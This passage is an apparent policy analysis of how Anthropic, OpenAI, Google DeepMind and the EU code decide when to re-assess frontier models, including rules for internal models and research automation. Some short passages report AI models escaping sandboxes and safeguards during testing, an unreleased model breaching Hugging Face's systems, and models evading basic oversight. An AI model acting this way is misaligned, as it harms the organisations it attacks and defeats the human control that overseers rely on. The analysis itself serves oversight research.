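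Using judgement can also lead Anthropic to assess a model that a fixed multiple would have missed. If a model's effective compute had grown only 1.5x, the compute clause would not have required an assessment, even if the model had gained one dangerous skill. Anthropic can now call such a model significantly more capable and analyse it. Under the old policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time, but could not waive one that the fixed rule required.

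#### The schedule and the baseline

The schedule is the firmest part of the new rule, but it allows gaps longer than "three to six months." Since July 2026, a Risk Report has only had to cover the models in use on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date can go uncovered for about seven months, because the current report can appear a month later and the next one six months after that. The gap could be the same under the 2024 rule.

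Anthropic said the coverage date would let it hold the reports to a higher standard without having to include very recent changes at short notice. It had lengthened the testing interval in 2024 for much the same reason. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the part on misalignment alone is more than 60 pages long.

Anthropic also changed the baseline. In version 3.0, it compared a new public model with those in the most recent Risk Report. By July it was comparing new models with any it had publicly analysed, so the baseline can rise with each release. The regular reports limit this effect, because even a model that never counts as a significant advance must appear in the next report.

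The wording may leave another gap. The published analysis of an earlier model can concern biological weapons, misalignment or automated research. On a literal reading, a model that Anthropic had analysed only for biological risk could serve as the baseline for a new model whose main danger lies in automated research. The new model might then need no separate analysis, even though Anthropic had never published one on that danger.

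#### Internal use and training

The new rule is clearer than the old one about models a company uses before release or never releases. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic had to assess such a model if it met the 4x condition, but did not have to tell the public. It now has to publish an analysis if the model poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds named in the policy. At a minimum, its Risk Reports must cover any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The August report analyses Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2", and has a section on how it covers unreleased models.

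The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the risk is greater, not when the model first poses it. The policy sets no deadline for that determination, so there could be long delays. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company admitted in a share prospectus in autumn 2026 that it had not always immediately recognised a significant acceleration in model development.

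The rule for internal models also became narrower. In February it covered significant risks of every kind in Anthropic's list of thresholds, including chemical and biological weapons, but by July it covered only misalignment and automated research. If an internal model gained a new ability to help design a biological weapon, that alone would not require a published analysis until the company released the model, even though someone could steal its weights before then. This gap may rarely matter, because such a model would probably have improved at research too.

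Required testing has been cut back more for models still in training. The 2023 rule explicitly required tests in the middle of a training run, and the 2025 rule measured effective compute during pretraining. The 2026 triggers apply only once people are using a model, inside or outside the company. Anthropic still has some earlier checks, and its August report describes a review before internal deployment and monitoring during training. But the company does not have to stop and assess a partly trained model after any fixed amount of growth.

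#### What an analysis has to contain

The July 2026 policy does not require the analysis of a single model to meet any equivalent of the four criteria for a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic must discuss how the model affects its earlier conclusions about risk, but it could do so with new tests, existing tests or argument alone.

The requirements for a full Risk Report are more detailed. Anthropic must describe the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, give its reasoning on each threat and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It can analyse similar models together. But the policy no longer sets a standard for elicitation or requires a forecast for the period until the next report, so a report could describe current risk accurately but include little about the following six months.

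It does add a review of past decisions. In each report, Anthropic must discuss any in-scope model it put into internal use between reports, how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This could expose a missed re-assessment, but only after the company had been using the model for some time.

### The arguments for and against

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. There is a reasonable case for this view of the re-assessment rules. Anthropic had not published how it derived the 4x figure, and ordinary measurement error could determine whether a model reached it. Under the old rule, a developer that measured 3.9x could skip the thorough tests and publish no reasons. Anthropic must now at least explain its view of every public model in its regular reports.

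The new policy also gives more people a chance to object. At least 200 employees receive each report in full. If a report covers a model that has crossed the research-automation threshold and the public version omits important information, an independent organisation with no financial interest in Anthropic must review the missing parts and publish an opinion. An experienced reviewer might notice a weak argument, which a numerical trigger would not detect.

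Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, went further and held that specific commitments had been a mistake from the start. The blogger thezvi reports this view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and disagrees with much of it. Thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises, but argued that people had relied on them when making important decisions. In thezvi's view, breaking them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust such promises in future.

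That criticism is mainly about the promise not to build dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it applies to the trigger too. A re-assessment rule is useful to outsiders because it lets them know in advance when a company will have to do another assessment. If the company can rewrite the rule when it becomes inconvenient, outsiders can't plan around it. After February, Anthropic revised its policy four times, about five weeks apart on average, which was more often than it had to publish a Risk Report.

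In a second post, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and said it depended on trust because Anthropic could change its contents at any time. However, thezvi thought some parts might influence the company's behaviour, including the regular reports and the requirement that senior staff approve major advances in capability. Trust matters especially for the word "significantly", because Anthropic decides both what it means and whether a model meets that standard.

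Thezvi also passes on an objection from another writer, aysja, that if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the abilities that might require a pause, this is a bad sign for the whole experiment in voluntary self-governance. Anthropic could fairly reply that every developer faces the same difficulty, and that a number such as 4x only hides it. But uncertainty is usually a reason to test earlier, and removing the number does not reduce the risk.

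TuttoTech reports a related fear among observers that risk could rise gradually under the new policy without ever setting off an alarm. The 4x rule did not fully prevent this, because each assessment set a new baseline and a model could pass every time. But it did require Anthropic to run an assessment after a stated amount of measured growth. Under the new rule, the only trigger that does not depend on a judgement of significance is the date of the next report.

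How much was lost by dropping the fixed multiple therefore depends on the pace of progress. At about 30x a year, a compute clause that counted every gain would have required an assessment only slightly before the six-month limit. At the faster pace that METR's estimate implies for Anthropic, it would have required two in six months. Under the 2026 policy, those two extra analyses are required only if Anthropic considers each advance significant.

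Anthropic could have kept a fixed multiple as a minimum. For example, the policy could require an analysis whenever the company judged a model significantly more capable, and always once the model's measured effective compute reached 4x. The measurement would still be imprecise, and the company would have to maintain its scaling lines and publish the result. But employees and outside reviewers could detect at least the clearest failures to re-assess.

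By the end of 2026, the rule for internal models had become more important. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research-automation threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. During the pause, the trigger for public deployment will rarely apply. Models can still improve inside the company, where only the regular reports and the 30-day rule would require a published analysis. UA.News reports that Anthropic was considering another update to the policy, intended to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

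## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU code of practice use now?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer commit to re-testing their models at a fixed multiple of effective compute. OpenAI dropped its 2x step in April 2025, and Google's April 2026 framework omits the 6x step and three-month interval from 2024. Both companies now do most of their required testing before a release and use their own judgement to decide which later changes require more testing. The only fixed interval for reviewing a model again is six months, which OpenAI set out in a document written to comply with new laws, including the EU's AI Act.

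### What OpenAI dropped in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the 2023 beta's 2x step without replacing it with another multiple, and also drops the monthly risk reports. Its change log lists twelve key changes, including the removal of the "low" and "medium" risk ratings, but includes neither of these two changes, so OpenAI gave no direct reason for abandoning the 2x step.

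OpenAI gave a clue in its general explanation for the update, writing that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". These advances let it release better models more often, and it wanted automated tests that could keep up.

That is a good argument against requiring re-tests after a set increase in raw compute, but a weaker one if the rule uses effective compute, which should rise whenever performance does. A rule requiring a re-test each time effective compute doubles would have applied to the jump to o1, which Epoch AI put at about ninefold, provided OpenAI measured the finished model.

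Testing at every release can also mean more tests than testing at every 2x increase in effective compute. At Anthropic's old estimate of 35x growth a year, effective compute doubles in about 71 days, so a company that released a stronger model every month would test more than twice as often under the new rule. Testing at release gives weaker protection when a model spends a long time in training or internal use first.

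### Which systems OpenAI has to test

The 2025 framework covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with in a Safeguards Report, its written account of the protections in place. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally;
- any agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents used only inside the company;
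- any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, that makes the existing reports on it out of date;
- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

This rule focuses testing on the dangers that matter. A model could get much better at translation without coming any closer to a threshold for biological weapons, and a trigger set at a fixed multiple might still require weeks of expert testing. The drawback is that OpenAI has to judge, before running the tests, whether a model could plausibly reach a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, settles unclear cases.

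Covering internal agents closes part of a serious gap, because a company can use a powerful agent for months without releasing it. But the agent must be "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", and OpenAI does not say whether it means its own frontier or the whole industry's. If it means the industry's, an internal agent that only caught up with a rival's would not count. A series of agents, each slightly better than the one before, might not count either, unless OpenAI compared each with the last one it had tested.

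OpenAI's wording on updates is also awkward, because a company usually discovers an unexpected gain by measuring it, and OpenAI does not specify what it must measure after each update. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that models distilled or fine-tuned from one below the "high" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Anthropic's 2025 rule also let a company skip thorough tests by default, but it required a preliminary measurement and gave a number to compare it with.

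If OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a model still in training could pose a severe risk before release, the company will choose a suitable checkpoint to assess. The 2023 rule required tests during training regardless of forecasts. A forecast can justify testing earlier than a fixed step would, but a company that underestimates a model won't schedule the test that could correct its mistake.

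### How often the automated and deeper tests run

OpenAI divides its tests into two kinds. Scalable evaluations are automated, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives are slower and more expensive, and may include expert attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluations or laboratory studies.

Every covered model goes through the scalable evaluations before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action.

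OpenAI therefore runs the automated tests whenever it deploys something the framework covers. It calls the deep dives "periodic" in the framework's introduction but sets no interval, and elsewhere leaves their timing to the advisory group. This is a weakness, because deep dives are supposed to check whether the automated tests are accurate. If those tests miss a skill that a biologist would quickly notice, the scores stay low, nobody has an obvious reason to call in a biologist, and the next model goes through the same tests without a deep dive.

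OpenAI's standard for elicitation partly makes up for this. Testers are meant to use the model's most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should also include fine-tuning. As written, this standard is stricter than the basic fine-tuning that Anthropic required in 2025.

Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's framework how demanding the tests are. AI Lab Watch objected in a critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that OpenAI did not discuss the details of its capability evaluations. OpenAI refers readers to the system cards of past models for those details. The cards help readers check past decisions, but they don't commit OpenAI to any particular test or indicative threshold for the next model.

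### The rewrite announced in August 2026

The framework's focus on deployment proved too narrow in the summer of 2026. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

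In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI explained that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that it wanted an approach that extended beyond the existing framework. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved.

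Delaying a large training run until smaller ones have produced enough evidence partly serves the same purpose as a mid-training trigger, because it limits how much a model can grow before somebody examines it. OpenAI did not say how much larger the next run could be, so that remained a matter of judgement.

It also now requires the new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools if the model is "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is an earlier OpenAI model. Because this reference point is fixed, OpenAI can't avoid the requirement by making a series of small improvements. The same is true of Anthropic's promise of sabotage reports for models clearly beyond Claude Opus 4.5.

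Monitoring also works between assessments. OpenAI's system checks a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, whereas a round of dangerous-capability tests can take a month. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. But monitoring detects only what a model is doing, so it can miss a dangerous skill for a long time if nobody asks the model to use it.

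More frequent testing would not have removed the risk, because the tests themselves can be dangerous. Axios reports that OpenAI and other companies had faced scrutiny over incidents during testing in which models escaped their safeguards and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to keep a model away from outside systems. A trigger that requires more tests of hacking ability also creates more occasions when a model is trying to hack something, so it needs to be combined with rules for containing the model.

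OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November. In the April 2025 update, it said it expected to revise the framework again before any model reached the "critical" level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first critical model, but still linked to the April 2025 update. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

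In the September post, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it described full safety cases as a goal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and companies in aviation and nuclear power already use them. The documentation requirement would apply to the stage of training that has produced many recent gains.

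### A review before each new stage

By 18 November OpenAI had moved to a staged system. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, when the company trains and tests a model in sandboxes; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards and judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

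This makes access the main trigger. A model that moves from a sandbox to an employee's computer can do more harm even if its capabilities have not changed, and a rule based on effective compute would show no growth at all. Suppose a model grows from 1x to 8x during five months of training, employees then use it for three months, and the company finally releases it:

| OpenAI's rule | Required assessments |
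|---|---|
| Beta of 2023 | During training, as growth since the last test passes 2x, and again after training |
| Framework of April 2025 | Before release; earlier if the model is an agent that substantially advances the frontier, or if forecasts suggest severe risk in development |
| Reviews of November 2026 | Before internal use, and again before release |

The 2026 reviews cover the three months of internal use better than the 2025 framework, which might have left them out, but the 2023 rule still set the clearest schedule for the five months of training. OpenAI now relies on other protections during training, including continuous attempts to break its own sandboxes and training without live internet access. It also tests during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

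A stage can last a long time, however. If employees use a model for a year while OpenAI keeps improving it, the model enters internal use only once. Reviews by stage will catch those improvements only if the company treats each substantial update as a new model or limits how much the old one may change.

### What became of Google's 6x and three months

Google has revised its framework three times since May 2024. It published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The current version gives neither a compute multiple nor a number of months between assessments.

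Google gave no reason for dropping the old rule. Its change log gives only the dates of the two 2025 versions. For version 3.1, it lists several changes but not the removal of the rule, so the rule may have been dropped in 2025. However, one entry, "more detail on our risk management process", is vague enough that it could include the removal.

In its place, Google uses two levels of testing. It runs the full round, which it calls a critical capability assessment, before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Google can exempt low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers.

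Google first gives later versions of the same model a less extensive check. When it finishes a post-training run, it conducts what it calls a material capability change assessment on various checkpoints, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It may also run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Another full round of testing is required only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

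Google compares each version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, as Anthropic did in 2025. This baseline is sound because a series of small updates can together trigger a new full assessment.

The procedure has no threshold at which an increase must count as material. One reviewer could reasonably call a threefold gain material, while another might wait for a sixfold one. Requiring that the change threaten the safety argument makes the decision more relevant to danger but harder to check. If Google had argued that a model was safe because it couldn't guide laboratory work, a large gain in programming might not matter to that argument, but someone outside the company would need to see the argument to know.

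Google counts versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same original training run. If Google built a long series of models on one base, as SemiAnalysis claimed OpenAI had done, they might all count as versions of one model. Google would then use the change assessment, which takes less work than the full round, to decide whether each version needed the full round.

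The new procedure also has no clear replacement for the three-month clause. Google usually does a change assessment after a new post-training run, but users can improve a model through better prompts and scaffolding without any new training by Google. Google says it conducts further analysis "as appropriate", which can include monitoring models after release. This monitoring could reveal such gains, but Google doesn't have to check for them by any set date.

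### Alert thresholds and tracked levels

Google removed the 6x figure but kept the idea of a safety buffer. It sets an alert threshold for each of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The alert threshold is meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

Google now describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. Whether a small margin is enough depends on the time between assessments. If effective compute grows 30x a year, the best model's effective compute grows about 2.3x in three months and 5.5x in six. An alert set at half the effective compute of the critical level would then be slightly too late if assessments are three months apart and much too late if they are six months apart. Google publishes neither the margin nor an interval between assessments, so outsiders can't do this calculation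 for its real tests.

Google's framework lets the company test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. A fixed six-month clause lacks this flexibility. But Google must first notice that progress has sped up, and simulations by Ho and colleagues suggest that this could take months.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. Most plans centre on stronger security and safeguards. If Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. Updating it is sensible if the original test was too easy, but a company under commercial pressure can also respond to a warning by changing the threshold. The evidence for each change therefore deserves as much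 scrutiny as the original result.

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones. Google introduced them to capture risks of significant harm at a lower level of capability than the severe harm its critical levels concern. There are two so far:

- In chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the tracked level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm.
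- In the area of misalignment, it reaches the level if it understands its own situation, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control without further safeguards.

Google does not set alert thresholds for the tracked levels, though it uses the same early warning tests to judge how close a model is to them. It also requires less of a model that reaches a tracked level. For example, the model needs only an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, rather than the safety case required at a critical level.

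Once a model reaches the misalignment level, Google will also carry out "periodic" assessments of the remaining risk, though it again doesn't say how often. These include the risk from high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating machine-learning research. The assessments continue even if the model doesn't improve, so they could catch changes in how staff use the model as well as changes in the model itself.

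Outside that case, Google's rules for internal models are less definite. If a model has reached one of Google's research or misalignment levels, Google must review the remaining risk before a high-risk internal deployment. But the only full assessment with fixed timing is the one before external release. For a model that stays inside the company, Google commits to its risk process "as appropriate" during development and decides for itself when to check which levels the model has reached.

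### The EU code, as OpenAI applies it

Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the code and a Californian law. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its own approach, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* has the clearest rules on re-assessment of any of its recent documents.

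Under the code, OpenAI writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each covered model. The report explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and lists the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. These conditions can serve as re-testing triggers specific to that model. For example, a company that argues a model is safe because the model can't work alone for more than a few hours can state in advance that a longer working time would invalidate the argument. Later measurements can then be checked against that limit.

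Under the EU code of practice, OpenAI must carry out a new risk assessment and update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include a material change in capability through further post-training, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. An incident or a new connection between the model and other systems would not trigger a clause based on compute or elapsed time.

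Google's condition for another full assessment has almost the same wording, covering changes that could "materially undermine" the justification for accepting a model's risks. The similarity suggests that the code has influenced both companies' rules, though Google does not say that its wording comes from the code.

#### The six-month check

Whatever else happens, OpenAI will decide once every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable frontier models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

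- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's own definition.

OpenAI's rule is weaker than Anthropic's old calendar clause, which required a comprehensive assessment. OpenAI has to make a decision after six months, but it can decide to do nothing. The rule still has some value because someone has to consider whether the model has changed, and a regulator could later ask what they concluded.

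The exception for a coming release saves a company from rewriting a report on a model it is about to replace, but the release may be delayed. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If a company had skipped an update because it expected a release like that, the older model would have stayed in use with an old report. A careful version of the rule would require the update as soon as the release was delayed.

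#### Lighter tests and the use of compute

OpenAI also describes "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points, to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. The two triggers it names are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. Neither has a numerical threshold. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run these tests and that the trigger points "may include" these two, so it remains free to choose whether and when to test.

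Quick tests at well-chosen points could address much of the problem that effective compute was meant to solve. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, even though passing them does not prove that it has. A company could run such tests on every update and save longer evaluations for models that the quick tests cannot rule out. These tests would measure dangerous skills directly, whereas a 4x step in effective compute relies on a general score, but the company would need a test for every skill it was worried about.

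OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This offers some of the protection of a buffer without anyone having to specify its size. However, it only covers uncertainty in existing test results, not increases in capability after the test.

These rules still use compute, but to decide which models they cover rather than when to re-test them. OpenAI's governance framework uses legal compute thresholds to define its scope. As passed in 2024, the AI Act presumed that a model carried systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A fixed threshold like this doesn't separate a model already above it from a successor trained with ten times as much compute. If the rule instead required re-assessment after a set increase in compute, such as 4x, the successor would trigger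 it.

The code's approach is also limited mainly to deployed models. OpenAI applies its governance framework to models it has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal models when the risk is that they might evade oversight. The company's other rules would have to cover a model still in training.

### How the current rules compare

The large developers have replaced numerical triggers with words such as "material", "substantial" and "significantly", and their firmest duties apply when they release a model. Outsiders can now check fairly easily whether a company published an assessment with a new model, but it is much harder for them to check whether it should have assessed an update or an internal model, because the company makes that judgement in private.

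A few other frameworks still included specific numbers when METR compared them in December 2025, such as Naver's quarterly target and Microsoft's six-monthly check. The table shows the main rules as of late 2026.

| Rule | Multiple | Interval | Stage of development | Judgement of significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own rules | None in the 2025 framework | No fixed period | Before deployment; from 2026, a review before internal use and before release | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold; substantial or unexpected gains |
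| Google, April 2026 | None | No fixed period; "periodic" checks after the misalignment level | Before the first external release; a lighter check after post-training runs; a risk review before high-risk internal use at some levels | A "material" increase that could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | None for re-testing; total compute helps decide which models are covered | A decision every six months on updating the report | Before deployment; possibly a lighter test when an updated model is released | Whether the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined" |
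| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | A report every three to six months | At public deployment; within 30 days of a finding about an internal model | "Significantly" more capable, or significantly greater risk |

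## Do these triggers catch gradual gains in AI research automation?

These triggers catch some gradual gains, but often late. They can make a developer examine its models at regular points as AI takes over more of its research, but the developer still has to decide how much automation is too much. In 2026 Anthropic's schedule led to a review at about the right time, but the result was so close to the threshold that nobody could be sure whether the company had crossed it.

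Research automation is a hard case for these triggers because it can grow without a new model, as staff hand more work to the ones they already have. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how it could also accelerate itself (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves). If AI does a large share of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of that work, and each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor.

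### What counts as crossing

All three developers describe the danger in terms of what AI can do in research and how fast research then progresses. The table gives the thresholds in versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.4 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and in the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Framework | What AI can do | How fast progress goes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher (the lower threshold) | About 1,000x growth in a year, where 35x was normal (the higher threshold) |
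| Anthropic, July 2026 | The work of all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": as useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. "Critical": a superhuman research scientist | "Critical": a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
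| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

A company progressing at twice its old pace would meet Anthropic's speed threshold and perhaps Google's, but OpenAI's requires five times the pace of 2024.

Anthropic's 2025 threshold was two years of growth at 35x a year happening in one year, which is 1,225x, rounded to 1,000x. The 2026 version replaced this fixed figure with double the normal rate, so growth of 9x a year from compute and algorithms would have to rise to about 81x. The 81x threshold is not easier to reach than the 1,000x one, because the older figure also counted post-training gains and assumed faster growth in compute. If normal growth is 35x a year, the new rule also gives 1,225x.

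The main change in the 2026 version is that the cause of the doubling now matters. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic also compares the new pace with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

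The pace has to be double both of these, so a constant rate doesn't count, even if AI is doing most of the work. Suppose good ideas become harder to find, and growth would slow from 9x a year to 3x without AI, but AI keeps it at 9x. That is double the expected rate, since one year of 9x growth equals two years of 3x growth, but it is no faster than before, so the company hasn't met the threshold. The condition follows from the danger Anthropic describes, that AI research could speed up until every other threat on its list develops very quickly. If the pace stays steady, society has as long to prepare as it had before.

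That reasoning leaves out the risk that people may understand less and less of the work even if its pace stays steady. Zinner reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" until no group of people can easily understand or control them. The other half of the threshold is met only when AI fully replaces the research staff, so it would not catch this problem until then.

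### Where the gains come from

An AI company can automate more of its research because it has a stronger pretrained model, because it has improved the model with post-training and tools, or because it uses the same model more widely or cheaply. Anthropic's old clauses treated these very differently:

| Source of gain | Compute clause | Calendar clause |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger pretrained model | Counts it as growth in effective compute | Requires a new assessment after six months anyway |
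| Better post-training and tools | Counts it only if the developer measures the finished model | Counts months as a stand-in for it |
| Wider or cheaper use of the same model | Shows no growth | Requires a new assessment after six months, which finds the same skills |

A company could cut the cost of running a model by 90% and then have it run ten times as many experiments. The model would get the same score on every test, so its effective compute wouldn't have changed. An assessment of what one copy of the model can do would also give the same result, even though the company's research might be moving much faster.

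This kind of growth can be very large. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Peter Wildeford's offhand estimate that AI companies apply something like 10,000 times as much compute to their own AI systems as ordinary users do. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, testing a single agent with an ordinary amount of compute reveals little about what the company can do with the model.

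The old rule did not measure how widely staff used a model. The 2026 threshold could register the effect of that use, because it counts faster progress from any source, but only after the extra work has produced better models. The regular Risk Reports can also discuss internal use. Neither the threshold nor the reports set a level of use at which Anthropic must reassess.

Small increases in automation can also have growing effects. Imagine that AI takes over a share of the research and finishes it instantly, while people do the rest, one task after another, at their old speed. Then

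speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share done by AI)

Automating 1% of AI research makes almost no difference to its speed. At 26% the work goes about 1.35 times as fast, at 51% twice as fast, and at 76% more than four times as fast. Each step is 25 percentage points, but the last one speeds up the work the most, and a company used to harmless increases could easily misjudge it.

Real research differs from this in two ways. AI also helps with tasks that people still lead, which would raise the speed-up. But experiments need computers as well as researchers, so progress speeds up less than the researchers' work does. In a footnote to its threshold, Anthropic likewise distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

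### The case for the triggers, and the case against

The best argument for a numerical trigger is that small gains add up until they reach it. If the developer measures growth from the last model that had a full assessment, it can't avoid a new assessment by dividing progress into small releases. This applies directly to gains from stronger models, and to gains from post-training if the developer measures finished models.

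A compute trigger can also respond to wider use of AI agents in research without measuring that use. If 30,000 agents help a company find better training methods, the next model will have more effective compute and will trigger a re-test sooner, provided that someone measures the model promptly after training.

The argument that these triggers miss gradual gains is that they set when a developer must re-test a model, but not what counts as crossing a threshold. Each assessment also restarts the count toward the next one. Suppose AI leads 10% of a company's research at one assessment, 20% at the next and 30% at the one after. Each time, the company can truthfully report that AI doesn't do the whole job of a researcher. The company has complied with the trigger, but its reports don't establish whether 30% is dangerous.

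This weakness is worst when a threshold describes only the end of a process. In its first Risk Report, dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report's automated-research section in May and objected that this argument overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before it fully automated anything.

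METR also thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The assessment therefore took place at a sensible time. Its question left out partial automation, and running the assessment every three months would not have corrected that.

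A developer can reduce the problem by setting warning levels well below the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do these was safely below both research thresholds. Once models could do them, the test was of little further use. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by summer 2026, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish them.

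Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. For gradual automation, these thresholds would probably help more than changing the testing interval.

### A test: February to August 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how automated its AI research is. It rates each part of the research from AL0 (no AI role) to AL5 (full AI autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Business Today reports that the share of work Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. AI had at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic did not report full autonomy in any area it measured.

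These figures come from the company itself, which acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries risks. With only two data points, we also can't tell whether the share rose steadily or jumped when a new model arrived. Still, a change from under 1% to about a quarter in six months is large enough to test the rules on.

Anthropic dropped the 4x rule on 24 February, so any re-test dates under that rule are hypothetical. This section assumes that the last full assessment ended on 10 February, when Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and that someone kept measuring effective compute.

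| Rule | When it would have required an assessment |
|---|---|
| 4x in effective compute, at 30x growth a year | About 9 July |
| 4x in effective compute, at 1.9 times that pace | About 29 April, and again about 16 July |
| Six months since the last assessment | 10 August |
| Risk Report every three to six months | August at the latest |
| Share of research led by AI | Never, because no such clause existed |

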